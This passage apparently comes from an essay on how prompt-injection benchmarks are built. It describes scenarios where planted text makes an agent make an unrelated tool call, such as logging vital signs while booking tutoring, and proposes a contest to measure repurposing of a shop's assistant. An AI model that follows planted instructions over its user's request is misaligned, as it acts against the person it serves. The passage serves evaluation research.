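Kurakin and colleagues designed their scenarios to avoid this problem. The attacker's goal was always a tool call that was unrelated to the user's request and not necessarily harmful. In one example, a user books a tutoring session, and planted text makes the agent record a set of vital signs in a health tracker. Models did much worse on these scenarios than on attacks from the Gray Swan contest, but the difference can't be attributed to the harmless goals alone, because the contest attacks were old texts and the swarm wrote new ones for each target. Running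 the same swarm with harmful and harmless goals would separate the two effects.

Even these scenarios involve planted text and a single tool call, whereas a customer who wants Python from Marlow's assistant types the request directly and wants a long written answer. OffTopicEval covers such requests, but mostly with a fixed set of disguises. A contest that paid people to get working programs out of a shop's assistant, and recorded how many messages each program took, would measure repurposing much more directly.
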